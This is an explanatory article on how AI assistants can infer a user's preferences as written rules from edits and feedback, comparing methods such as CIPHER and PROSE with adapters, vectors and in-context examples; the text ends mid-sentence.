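# Learning a user's preferences as written rules from edits and feedback

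## What does it mean to learn a user's preferences as written rules?

Learning a user's preferences as written rules is a way of personalising an AI assistant. When a person edits or criticises the assistant's work, a language model writes a rule describing what that person seems to want, such as "leave out the greeting in emails to close colleagues". The assistant receives these rules in later tasks and should follow them. Because the rules are in plain language, the person can also read, correct or delete them.

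Commercial assistants already work this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, its programming assistant, Claude Code, can keep notes on the user's corrections and on approaches the user has confirmed. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes a background process that reviews a person's past ChatGPT conversations and writes a summary the person can read and edit. Other systems also learn preferences but store them as numbers inside or alongside the model, where nobody can read them.

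### Language models, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on a very large body of text.

A prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it. It contains the user's request and usually the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes the surrounding software adds. The model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next by itself. If a user corrects a draft on Monday, the correction affects Tuesday's draft only if the software includes it in the new prompt or someone changes the model's weights.

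Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, typically using pairs of requests and good answers. To fine-tune for a single user, engineers usually leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on called an adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used kind, replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With 8 columns in *B* and 8 rows in *A*, the adapter for that matrix holds 65,536. What the model has learned about the user is spread over those numbers, so nobody can look through them and find a written rule such as "no greetings".

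### One edit, several explanations

Suppose that a user asks an assistant to draft an email to a colleague. The user deletes the greeting and the last paragraph and sends the rest. The assistant's software now has the draft and the revised text, and at least five explanations fit the difference:

- The user dislikes greetings in emails.
- The user wants shorter emails, and these two parts were the easiest to cut.
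- The user writes informally to this colleague, but would greet a client.
- The last paragraph was wrong, perhaps because it promised something the user never agreed to, and the greeting went for some unrelated reason.
- The email continued an exchange from the same morning, where a second greeting would look odd.

The explanations call for different drafts only at the next task. Suppose the user next asks for a detailed email to a new client. If the user dislikes greetings, the assistant should write a full-length email without one. If the user wants brevity, the email should be shorter. If the reason was informality with the colleague, the client should get the usual formal draft. If the paragraph was simply wrong, the edit may not reflect any stylistic preference. If the assistant wrongly leaves out the greeting, the user has to type it back in.

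A latent preference is something the user wants but does not say. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) explain that preferences stay latent either because people are not fully aware of them or because people leave them out of their requests. The user in the example may never have noticed writing differently to this colleague. OpenAI similarly distinguishes instructions ("don't bring up Stan again") from personal constraints, such as being vegetarian, and implicit preferences, such as a San Francisco-area user wanting local suggestions without asking for them.

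A rule is a written instruction about how the assistant should behave for one user. Some authors call it a principle. A preference description is a short text made of one or more rules. Any rule goes beyond its evidence because it covers emails that the user has not yet seen. Its scope is the range of situations in which it applies, including its conditions and exceptions. "Dislikes greetings" and "informal with this colleague" both lead the assistant to omit the greeting, and differ only in scope.

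People who write their own rules immediately have to decide when each one applies. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) collected 79 rules that professionals at a technology company had written for chatbots they designed. Some applied at every turn, such as a limit of 20 words per reply. Others applied only under a condition, such as asking for the user's location before recommending a restaurant. Scope is even harder to infer from an edit than from a written rule. The deleted greeting doesn't show whether the user wanted it removed for one colleague, all colleagues or everybody.

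### Signal, stored form and use

Every system of this kind takes a signal from the user, stores what it learns in some form, and uses the result. Designers can vary the signal, the form and the use separately.

Of the signals an assistant can learn from, an edit takes the least extra effort from the user, who needs a correct email anyway, whereas developers have to pay annotators to rank answers. But an edit doesn't include the reason for the change. A rewrite looks similar, but the user writes it to teach the assistant a better answer. A critique, such as "too formal for her", can rule out several explanations at once. Praise shows what to keep. Edits show this poorly, because users may leave text alone that they merely tolerate. The assistant can also ask a question, such as whether to drop greetings everywhere or only with this colleague. The answer would settle the rule's scope, but asking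 interrupts the user.

Xie and colleagues point out in their *Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment* that one person's interactions are often too few for a system to learn much from.

The system can store the draft and the edited version and show both to the model as in-context examples next time, without stating a rule. The model then has to interpret the edit again at each use, and nobody learns which of the five explanations it acts on. If the system writes a rule instead, it interprets the edit earlier, and the user can see that interpretation. The system can also store the preference as a vector, which is a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal calculations towards one user, or as an adapter, which changes the model's weights.

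Two recent systems give an idea of how much is stored for each user. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compares a private adapter for each user with a vector of eight numbers used with a large set of components shared by all users. *SPRInG* (2026) keeps an adapter and a small store of past examples for each user.

| Stored form | Cost per user | Can the user read it? | Can the user change it? |
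|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Claude Code loads at most 25 KB of its main notes file per conversation (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes, by editing a sentence |
| In-context examples | About 0.3 MB (*SPRInG*) | Yes, though the lesson stays unstated | Partly, by removing or replacing examples |
| Vector | 16 bytes, plus about 151 MB that all users share (Sui and colleagues) | No | Only indirectly, through new signals |
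| Changed weights (adapter) | 8.39 MB (Sui and colleagues); 6.2 to 12.3 MB (*SPRInG*) | No | Only by further training or by deleting the adapter |

In 2024 Gao and colleagues argued against fine-tuning for each user, partly because it is expensive, and adapters still take a lot of storage. *User as Engram* (2026) puts the storage for one million users at 14.2 terabytes with adapters and about 100 gigabytes with its own compact store. But the vector of Sui and colleagues takes less space than private adapters once a service has 17 users, and it outscored them on all 12 measures in six prediction and writing tasks. (The vector's 16 bytes don't include the user's history, which the method also consults.) Storage is therefore now a weak reason to prefer text. Written rules and examples also take up room in the prompt every time the assistant uses them.

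Gao and colleagues' second argument against fine-tuning does not depend on size. Developers test a model for safety before releasing it, and fine-tuning can make those test results no longer hold. Training on one person also takes more data than that person may ever supply, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds the risk of overfitting, where the model learns chance details of a few examples as if they were the person's habits.

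Written profiles have no obvious advantage in quality. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested all four forms on the same model. In tagging films as a given user would, accuracy was 0.592 with a written profile of the user, 0.598 with the best-performing number of retrieved past records, 0.679 with a private adapter and 0.751 with the paper's own learned vectors. The gaps were much smaller in writing headlines in the manner of a given journalist, where the scores for word overlap with the real headline were 0.193, 0.202, 0.202 and 0.219, in the same order. The profiles were summaries of past records, made without user corrections, and users could not repair a bad one, so the comparison leaves out much of what written rules are for.

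The simplest way to use a learned rule is to put it in the prompt for the next draft. A model can also compare a finished draft with the rule and revise the draft where the two disagree. Or developers can have a model produce answers that follow the rule, then fine-tune on those answers. But after fine-tuning, a user who edits the rule changes nothing until someone trains the model again, a difficulty that keeping the rule as text avoids.

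### From a developer's principles to one user's rules

Developers were the first to steer a model with a short written list. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to be less harmful using about ten principles they wrote themselves. A model answered a request meant to draw out harmful content, then criticised its answer against a randomly picked principle and rewrote it, repeating this several times. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the final versions. That model then produced pairs of answers, and a model chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a scoring model on those choices and used reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards answers with high scores. One motive was transparency, because anyone can read ten principles, but nobody can read through the tens of thousands of human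 judgements the usual method needs and work out what they add up to.

Principles of this sort are the same for everybody, so they don't describe how one particular person wants emails written. In 2023 researchers began to derive principles from a single user's reactions. Petridis and colleagues observed that a criticism typed into a chat stops having an effect when the chat ends. Their tool, ConstitutionMaker, turns praise, criticism or a rewrite into a lasting principle in the chatbot's prompt. Gao and colleagues developed a framework called PRELUDE and an algorithm that implements it, CIPHER, which infers a description of the user's preferences from edits alone.

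A principle written by a developer is a decision, and a model that departs from it is at fault. When an assistant infers a rule from a user's edit, such as a deleted greeting, the rule is only a guess about what that person wants. The assistant can follow it exactly and still get the email wrong, so the user has a practical reason to read it.

### Adaptation, transparency and control

Three tests show whether written rules serve a user better than stored examples or fine-tuning.

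Adaptation is how much closer the assistant's output gets to what the user wants, and how quickly. A common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the user's version. If the greeting has 3 tokens and the last paragraph has 40, the distance is 43, whichever of the five explanations is true. A falling distance over many emails means less work for the user, but it is only indirect evidence that the assistant has found the right reason. Adaptation also includes keeping up with change. OpenAI gives the example of a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore, which misleads the assistant once the trip is over.

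Transparency means that the user can find out what the assistant has inferred and what shapes its answers. A readable text helps, but it can be incomplete. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the summary shown to the user may omit details the system can draw on, and that the sources listed under a reply may not include every factor behind it. A user might read an accurate rule about greetings and still not know why the assistant removed the last paragraph.

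Control means that the user can change what the assistant has learned and that the change takes effect. Access to the text guarantees only the first of these. In ChatGPT, telling the assistant not to mention something again reduces later references to it but does not delete the original chat or file. In Claude Code, the notes are plain files that the user can edit or delete, but Anthropic describes them as "context, not enforced configuration". The model reads them and tries to comply, and if two instructions conflict, it may follow either. For anything that must happen every time, Anthropic advises setting up a hook, a command that the software runs regardless of what the model decides.

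## How can an agent infer written preferences from edits?

To learn from edits, an assistant has to write a description of the preference behind a user's changes to a draft, then find the right description when the next request arrives. Gao and colleagues define this problem and score solutions with the PRELUDE framework (preference learning from user's direct edits), and they use the CIPHER method to solve it. They call the assistant an agent, which here means a language model plus the software that builds its prompts and keeps its records.

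### The PRELUDE protocol

The user and the assistant work through a series of rounds, numbered *t* = 1 to *T*. Each round has five steps:

1. The user presents a context *x*ₜ, which is the request and any material that comes with it, such as notes for an email.
2. The assistant infers a preference description *f*ₜ from the earlier rounds and the new context.
3. The assistant uses *x*ₜ and *f*ₜ to write a draft *y*ₜ.
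4. The user edits the draft into *y*′ₜ. If the user changes nothing, *y*′ₜ is the same as *y*ₜ.
5. The assistant incurs a cost *c*ₜ, which is the edit distance between *y*ₜ and *y*′ₜ in tokens.

The assistant tries to minimize the sum *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_T. There is no separate training period, so mistakes in the first few rounds count as much as later ones. An assistant that learns a preference in 10 rounds scores better than one that needs 100, even if both end up writing equally good drafts.

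PRELUDE assumes that in each round one latent preference, *f*⋆ₜ, drives all the user's edits. This preference can have several parts, such as "bullet points, informal, with emojis", and can differ from one context to another. PRELUDE also assumes that the user would make the fewest possible edits if the assistant knew *f*⋆ₜ. That minimum may not be zero, because the model may apply a correct description badly and the user may edit inconsistently, so Gao and colleagues compare every method with an oracle that receives the true preference at the start of each round.

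The first assumption is strong because people also edit to correct errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, but PRELUDE has no separate category for such edits. If the last paragraph in the email example was wrong, an assistant built on PRELUDE may still turn the correction into a rule about short emails.

### How CIPHER works

CIPHER builds up a history instead of changing the model's weights. The history starts empty and gains one entry per round. Each entry pairs a vector representing a past context with a preference description. The designer chooses in advance the number *k* of past entries to retrieve, a threshold δ for the edit distance, and an embedding function φ, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts get similar vectors.

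In each round, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. **Embed the context.** CIPHER computes the vector φ(*x*ₜ).
2. **Retrieve similar contexts.** It finds the *k* entries whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to φ(*x*ₜ). For two vectors *u* and *v*, this is *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. If the history has fewer than *k* entries, CIPHER takes them all.
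3. **Merge the descriptions.** If *k* is more than 1, the language model receives the retrieved descriptions as a list and condenses them into one short phrase, *f*ₜ, containing the most represented preferences. If *k* is 1, the single retrieved description becomes *f*ₜ. In the first round *f*ₜ is empty.
4. **Generate the draft.** The model writes *y*ₜ from the context and *f*ₜ.
5. **Observe the edit.** The user turns *y*ₜ into *y*′ₜ, and CIPHER computes the edit distance *c*ₜ.
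6. **Choose what to store.** If *c*ₜ is at most δ, CIPHER keeps *f*ₜ. If *c*ₜ is greater than δ, the model compares the draft with the revised text and writes a new description that explains the changes.
7. **Store it.** CIPHER adds the chosen description to the history, together with φ(*x*ₜ).

A round therefore needs at most three calls to the language model, for merging, drafting and inferring.

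When the user accepts a draft almost unchanged, the description used to write it has probably worked. Without the threshold, CIPHER would still prompt the model to infer a preference from two nearly identical texts, and the model would generate a description saying that the user has none. CIPHER would store that description, and later searches could return it instead of the one that worked.

The descriptions contain little information about when they apply. CIPHER prompts the model for a short phrase describing the user's "generic preference" in writing style and formatting, with instructions to include only widely used preferences. The model is therefore likely to write "no greeting" rather than "no greeting when writing to this colleague". CIPHER uses the vector stored with each description to determine when to retrieve it, so a user could read and correct the phrase but could not tell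 from it which future emails it would affect.

### The email example over three rounds

Here is how CIPHER might handle the email example with *k* = 2 and a threshold of 5 tokens. The descriptions and numbers are invented.

In the first round, the user asks for an email to a colleague. The history is empty, so the assistant writes its usual draft. The user deletes the 3-token greeting and the 40-token last paragraph, a total of 43 tokens. This is above the threshold, so the model infers a description: "short emails, no greeting". Other explanations also fit the edit, but CIPHER keeps only this one.

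**Round 2.** The user asks for an email to a new client. The history has one entry, so CIPHER retrieves it, even though the two emails have little in common. The assistant writes a short draft with no greeting. The user adds a 4-token greeting and 30 tokens of detail, for a cost of 34. The model infers "polite greeting, full detail", and CIPHER stores this with the vector for the client email.

In round 3, the user asks for another email to the colleague. The first email is a much closer match, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 against 0.5 for the client email. But *k* is 2 and the history has two entries, so CIPHER retrieves both. The merging prompt lists their descriptions without the similarity scores, so it doesn't show that one is more relevant. The two descriptions differ on the greeting, and neither is in the majority. Suppose the model outputs "short emails with a greeting". The user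 then deletes the greeting, but this edit of 3 tokens is below the threshold, so CIPHER stores "short emails with a greeting" as the description for this colleague.

Because of the threshold, CIPHER mistakenly treats the 3-token edit here as approval of the draft, even though an edit that small can express a clear preference. If round 4 is another email to the colleague, CIPHER will probably retrieve the entries from rounds 1 and 3, which still conflict on the greeting.

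Setting *k* to 1 would have avoided the problem in round 3, because CIPHER would have retrieved only the first email. But a single bad inference then has more influence, since no other descriptions can outweigh it. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, retrieving five entries gave a lower edit distance than retrieving one on both tasks.

### The experiment

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two writing tasks, each lasting 200 rounds. In one, the assistant summarised news articles, Reddit posts, Wikipedia pages, abstracts of scientific papers and film reviews. In the other, it wrote emails from four kinds of notes. GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user, so the results come from a model that is now several generations old. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses the same two tasks to study fine-tuning.

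The simulated user's hidden preference depended on where the document came from. The user wanted brief bullet points with a parallel structure for a Wikipedia page, but a playful story for young children for a news article. Emails about personal problems had to be informal with no closing, while emails summarising a paper for a superior needed a professional greeting and closing. The assistant received documents from mixed sources without being told the source of each, so it had to work out the situation from the text alone.

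GPT-4 simulated the user in two stages. It first received the draft and the hidden preference and answered yes or no to whether the draft was good for someone with that preference. If the answer was no, GPT-4 revised the draft to fit the preference; otherwise, the draft stayed unchanged. The researchers added the first stage because GPT-4 always made changes when told to edit directly, even if the draft already met the preference.

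In the revising stage, GPT-4 received the draft and the preferred style but not the original article or notes, so it had no source for correcting factual mistakes. This setup builds in PRELUDE's first assumption, that a latent preference drives every edit, so the experiment doesn't test how well CIPHER works when users also correct errors.

CIPHER had five competitors besides the oracle:

- **No learning:** the assistant ignored all past edits.
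- **Explore, then exploit:** the model inferred one description from the first five rounds and used it for the remaining rounds.
- **Continual inference:** in every round, the model inferred a single description from all the edits so far.
- **In-context examples:** the assistant retrieved five similar past drafts with their edited versions and put them in the prompt.
- **Examples with reasoning:** the assistant retrieved past edits in the same way, but had to write down the preference before drafting.

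The researchers ran CIPHER with one or five retrieved entries and with BERT or MPNet as the embedding model. For each task, the table shows the best version of each method, with totals averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries: edit distance | Summaries: accuracy | Emails: edit distance | Emails: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | – | 31,103 | – |
| Explore, then exploit | 65,218 | 21.8% | 24,562 | 26.3% |
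| Continual inference | 57,915 | 23.3% | 26,852 | 24.3% |
| In-context examples | 38,560 | – | 30,949 | – |
| Examples with reasoning | 40,747 | 23.0% | 24,292 | 30.0% |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 47.8% | 8,391 | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 6,573 | 100% | 1,851 | 100% |

(Accuracy measures how often the inferred description was closest to the correct hidden preference. Random guessing would score 20% for summaries and 25% for emails.)

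CIPHER had the lowest edit distance on both tasks, apart from the oracle. Over 200 rounds, the simulated user changed an average of about 165 tokens per summary with CIPHER, 241 without learning and 33 with the oracle. For emails, the averages were 42, 156 and 9.

Even an assistant that knew the preference needed some edits, so a fair measure of CIPHER's progress is how much of the gap between no learning and the oracle it closed:

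- Summaries: (48,269 − 32,974) / (48,269 − 6,573) = 15,295 / 41,696, or about 37%
- Emails: (31,103 − 8,391) / (31,103 − 1,851) = 22,712 / 29,252, or about 78%

By the same measure, in-context examples closed about 23% of the gap on summaries and less than 1% on emails. The published prompt for the email version labels the retrieved emails as summaries of articles. If the researchers used it as printed, the label may have made the examples less useful.

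In-context examples also required more tokens, because the model had to process whole drafts rather than short phrases. Over the 200 summaries, the best in-context version used about 800,000 tokens, compared with 300,000 for CIPHER and 150,000 with no learning.

### When one description is worse than none

Both methods that used one description for every document did worse on summaries than no learning. Gao and colleagues suggest that a description pushes the model further towards one style than it would go by itself, so the user has more to change when the style is wrong. For example, if the assistant has learned from news articles to write playful stories for children, it might summarise a Wikipedia page as a fairy tale. A user who wants bullet points would then have more to change than if the assistant had written an ordinary factual summary.

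The result also depended heavily on chance. The edit distance for the explore-then-exploit method had a standard deviation of 17,466 across the three runs, compared with 957 for no learning. The method's only description came from the first five documents, so if those documents were an unrepresentative mix, it could not correct the description later.

On emails, the same two methods did better than no learning. The email preferences differed less from one another than the summary preferences did. Two of the four were for a casual or informal tone, and none required anything as unusual as a children's story. A single description was therefore less likely to produce a draft that the user had to rewrite completely.

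### How accurate were the descriptions?

Gao and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the description used in each round with all the hidden preferences for that task, using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. They counted a description as correct if it was closer to the preference for the document's true source than to any other. This test checks whether the description roughly captured the right style, so a description could pass while missing several parts of the preference.

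More accurate preference descriptions did not always mean fewer edits. On summaries, the most accurate version of CIPHER scored 56.5% for accuracy but had an edit distance of 37,637, while the version that scored 47.8% had a lower edit distance of 32,974. On emails, the version with the lowest edit distance was the least accurate of the four. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) criticised the benchmark partly because accuracy and edit distance were only weakly linked and the hidden preferences overlapped.

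By round 20 of the summary task, CIPHER had learned that summaries of paper abstracts should have emojis. It took longer to learn the question-and-answer format for film reviews. Its description of the preference in round 12 mentioned only a clear, factual style, while the one in round 123 named the format. Some descriptions mixed preferences from different sources. In round 19, the description for a Wikipedia page correctly included bullet points but also included a "Narrative Q&A Style", which was not part of the hidden preference.

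Gao and colleagues found three kinds of failure in CIPHER's work on summaries. The most common was a poor inference from the edit. The model often captured only part of a preference, and it regularly missed that the user wanted short sentences or a second-person narrative. Second, merging the retrieved descriptions sometimes made them too general. When some said "second-person narrative" and others just "narrative", the merged version often left out "second-person". Third, CIPHER sometimes retrieved the wrong entries, for instance treating a Wikipedia page like a film review because the page was on a related topic. One wrong entry out of five usually did little harm, because the merging prompt favoured preferences that appeared most often.

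### Did retrieval find the right context?

Retrieval mostly worked for summaries. In the best version of CIPHER, 76% of the retrieved entries came from the same kind of source as the new document, compared with 20% for random picks.

On emails, 25% to 27% of the retrieved entries came from the right source, depending on the version, while random picks would have given 25%. If these figures are correct, CIPHER's large improvement on emails did not come from finding past emails of the same type.

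The accuracy scores make this result more puzzling. If CIPHER had chosen past emails at random, its descriptions should have matched the right hidden preference about 25% of the time. They matched 36% to 49% of the time, and Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference. The edit distance may be low because CIPHER stores a description again whenever it leads to an accepted draft. Descriptions that suit many kinds of email would then become more common in the history, and even a poor search would often find one. The experiment did not test this explanation.

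### Checks with people

Gao and colleagues also ran two small human evaluations, both on summaries. In the first, seven evaluators from the researchers' personal network compared 15 pairs of summaries, one written with CIPHER and the other with in-context examples. They saw the preferred style and chose the summary they liked better. By majority vote, CIPHER won 11 of the 15 comparisons (73.3%). The paper also reports a 23.7% win rate for CIPHER against the oracle, but that isn't possible with 15 pairs, since three wins would be 20% and four would be 26.7%.

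In the second check, three people edited 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and some from the oracle, without knowing which method wrote each one. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of the oracle's. The total edit distance, averaged over the three people, was 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the oracle. If each method supplied half the summaries, people changed about 21 tokens per CIPHER summary, while the simulated user changed 165 on average over the full experiment.

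The participants in both checks worked from a preference the researchers had written for them. The checks therefore tested whether CIPHER's summaries matched a known preference, not whether CIPHER could learn what a real person wants. Gröner and Chiou (2026) later had people edit summaries in a simplified version of the experiment, without retrieval by context (*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*).

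### Context remains difficult for newer models

CIPHER assumes that a user has similar preferences in similar contexts. This assumption can fail when a small detail matters more than the rest of the text. Emails to a colleague and a client may discuss the same project in nearly the same words, and only the recipient's name shows that one needs a greeting.

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can infer preferences that depend on context. For example, a researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when working with Dr. Chen, but on computational methods when working with Dr. Park. In each of the benchmark's 756 cases, a model receives eight earlier conversations, in which a simulated user gradually reveals preferences through feedback, and must infer which preference applies to a new request. None of the ten models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude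 3.7 Sonnet, exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. This means that at least half of what each model inferred was not part of the true preference, and that each model missed at least 35% of the true preference. The models often failed to recognise which earlier conversations were relevant.

More recent memory systems have similar trouble. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four users over 99 sessions each, covering four months of work and personal life. The assistants had to learn how each user wanted to be helped, including whether to ask before acting. For example, a user might let the assistant act alone on work tasks but want to approve messages to family. The users never stated these preferences directly and showed them only in their reactions to what the assistant did.

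Li and colleagues tested four memory systems with four language models. The three systems that retrieved past information chose the right behaviour no more often than an assistant with no memory. The fourth, which kept its memory in files, chose better but also applied preferences in contexts where they didn't belong. The results show that retrieving preferences by context is still unreliable in 2026. They don't directly measure how CIPHER would perform with a newer model, because the preferences were about how an assistant behaves and were learned from reactions rather than edits.

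A model that finds the right preference must also recognize when to set it aside. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a list of 16 facts about a user that always contained the relevant preference. Each model answered the same request in two situations, one where the preference should guide the answer and one where it should not. In one case where the preference should not apply, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn, but Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

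The models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs that Lu and colleagues scored, but answered appropriately in both in only 3.6% to 18.3%. Neither shortening the list to five facts nor giving a stricter instruction about when to use them solved the problem.

CIPHER prompts the model to write a draft that addresses whatever preferences the description contains. If retrieval returns the colleague's "no greeting" preference for a client email, the model has no instruction to question it.

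## Can inferred descriptions be precise enough to beat stored examples?

CIPHER infers each preference description in a single step and stores it without checking whether it would improve a draft. The description is often something like "concise and clear", which fits many texts and adds little to what a language model would do anyway.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues developed PROSE (preference reasoning by observing and synthesizing examples) to infer more specific descriptions. PROSE tests a description by writing from it and comparing the result with the user's own text. It did much better than CIPHER, but in-context examples still scored higher on average.

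### Why a single step gives generic descriptions

A description can be true of a text and still be useless for writing another one like it. "Concise" describes the trimmed email to the colleague, but it also describes many emails this user would never send. The features a model would get wrong only show up when it writes from the description.

In Gröner and Chiou's experiment with GPT-4o, one participant cut a summary, and the model correctly inferred that the user had shortened it significantly. But the inferred preference didn't include the length before or after the cut, and later summaries were no shorter. A target such as "about 60 words" would have given the model a specific length to follow.

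Preference summaries written by an untrained model can also look much the same for different people. Several summaries in *POPI* (2025) share the heading "Tone and Language" and contain phrases such as "clear explanations and definitions".

Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, tested one-step descriptions on texts whose style they knew. Language models had written each text to follow between one and ten style instructions from a pool of 1,010. A small model, Ministral-8B, then described each text's style. Its descriptions matched the original instructions less well than random instructions from the same dataset did, whether measured by shared words, similarity of meaning or another model's judgement. The random instructions had an advantage because they were phrased like the correct ones, but the descriptions still matched less well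 when the researchers told Ministral-8B what length and sentence structure to use.

### How PROSE tests and revises a description

PROSE learns from texts the user has written, which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call demonstrations. When a new task arrives, it retrieves up to three relevant earlier texts and merges the preferences it inferred from them into one description. It then works as follows:

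1. The model writes a draft from the current description.
2. The model compares this draft with the user's own text for the same task.
3. The model revises the description to reduce the difference. The prompt asks for precise instructions and as few changes as possible, and tells the model not to soften existing preferences.
4. The model writes a new draft from the revised description, and the comparison starts again.

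The loop ends when the draft matches the user's text exactly, the description stops changing, or the model has made five revisions.

In one case, the hidden preferences included the style of an old-time radio show. The first description listed vivid imagery, a narrative style and addressing the reader directly. The fourth referred to a radio broadcast, and the fifth to a "classic radio broadcast". Revision can also add details that apply to only one text. In another case, where the user wanted the style of a podcast, the fifth description included the instruction to "conclude with harmony and enlightenment".

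PROSE therefore has a second stage, called consistency verification. The model splits the descriptions from all the revisions into components, such as "use emojis", and checks each one against the relevant earlier texts. A text that strongly contradicts a component gives it a score of −2, a neutral text 0, and a text that strongly confirms it +2. For a component *p* and *n* texts, the final score is the average:

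score(*p*) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

PROSE discards any component that scores below a threshold, which the researchers set between 0.25 and 0.75 depending on the model. This removed "include personal details about characters", which came from the content of one article. It also removed "use rhetorical questions sparingly", because the user asked them often. The true preference was to include rhetorical questions, so PROSE discarded the whole component when only "sparingly" was wrong.

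As a simpler precaution, *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) has the model write "not observable from samples" for any stylistic feature the samples don't show.

### The email example with PROSE

Here is how PROSE might handle the email to the colleague, treating the version the user sent as the user's own text. The descriptions and scores are invented.

The user deletes the greeting and closing paragraph from the first draft, and the model writes the description "keep emails short; omit the greeting". The next draft has no greeting, but it also leaves out two project details that the user kept, so brevity was a poor explanation for the edits. The model changes the description to "omit the greeting; keep all details; end without a closing paragraph", and the resulting draft is close enough to the user's version that the model stops revising the description.

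PROSE then checks the components against three earlier emails, two to this colleague and one to a client, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Component | Colleague, email 1 | Colleague, email 2 | Client email | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep emails short | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.33 | Discard |
| Omit the greeting | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.67 | Keep |
| Keep all details | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | Keep |
| End without a closing paragraph | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1.67 | Discard |

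The user's earlier emails have closing paragraphs, so the user probably deleted this one because of its content. CIPHER could not infer this from a single edit.

But verification can only keep or discard a component, not add the condition "when writing to this colleague", so PROSE keeps the greeting rule in a form that is wrong for clients. If two of the three emails had gone to clients, the average would have been −0.67 and PROSE would have discarded the rule.

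### From PRELUDE to PLUME

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also argued that PRELUDE was a poor test of whether a method had inferred the right preferences. They gave models every possible subset of the true preferences for each topic. Better descriptions should have led to much lower edit distances, but the correlation between PRELUDE's accuracy score and edit distance was only −0.43, where −1 would be perfect. The correlation weakened to −0.09 when the simulated user wrote each text from scratch instead of editing a draft.

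Edit distance is unreliable partly because texts that follow the same preference can use very different words. In one example, GPT-4o wrote two haikus about hot dogs from the same instruction, and the distance between them was 17. The first haiku was slightly closer to an ordinary one-sentence summary, at a distance of 16.

PRELUDE's simulated user also judged each draft only as needing edits or not. A draft that met 65% of the preferences could therefore pass without penalty, just like one that met all of them.

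The preferences overlapped. Four of the five sets for summaries contained "short", "brief" or "concise". Other preferences, such as "clear", described what a model does by default. As a result, an empty description scored 25% accuracy on the email task while PROSE scored 1%, even though the drafts written with PROSE needed far less editing.

Finally, a draft can influence how a user edits it. In one demonstration, the assistant wrongly used a question-and-answer format for a user who wanted a summary for young children. The simulated user simplified the wording but kept the questions, even though it used none when it wrote its own summary. An assistant that learned from the edited version could conclude that this user likes the format.

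The researchers' own benchmark, PLUME (preference learning from user memos and emails), keeps PRELUDE's two tasks, but the simulated user writes a separate text from the same material instead of editing the assistant's draft. The assistant then learns from the user's text. GPT-4o, which also plays the user, rates how well the assistant's draft shows each true preference, from −2 ("clearly contradicts") to +2 ("clearly exhibits"), and the draft's score is the average of these ratings. On PLUME, this score correlated at 0.73 with a judge's rating of how similar the inferred and true preferences were.

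Every preference set in PLUME has four parts, chosen to overlap as little as possible and to differ from a model's usual style. For news summaries, the user wants a step-by-step structure, a simile, ampersands instead of "and", and the style of a children's book. Few people would want all four, so PLUME mainly tests whether a method can learn conspicuous habits. The assistant is also given the identity of the user it is writing for, which avoids the retrieval problems that CIPHER had.

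Gröner and Chiou point out that people would have a worse experience if they had to write texts from scratch to teach an assistant. An email assistant might avoid this by learning from messages the user has already sent.

### Examples won on average

The researchers tested each method with four language models, using five writing samples per simulated user and repeating every test five times. They adapted CIPHER to learn from whole texts, because PLUME has no edits. The table gives the mean score for the two tasks and orders the models by their scores on a general knowledge test.

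| Model | No preferences | CIPHER | PROSE | In-context examples | PROSE with examples | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.05 | −0.17 | 0.67 | 1.42 | 1.38 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.98 | 0.31 | 1.08 | 1.36 | 1.49 | 1.82 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.99 | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o | −0.97 | 0.14 | 1.35 | 1.32 | 1.57 | 1.83 |
| **Average** | **−1.00** | **0.14** | **1.07** | **1.37** | **1.49** | **1.83** |

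Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that PROSE improved on CIPHER by 33%. This is the difference between the two scores as a share of the range from no preferences to the oracle:

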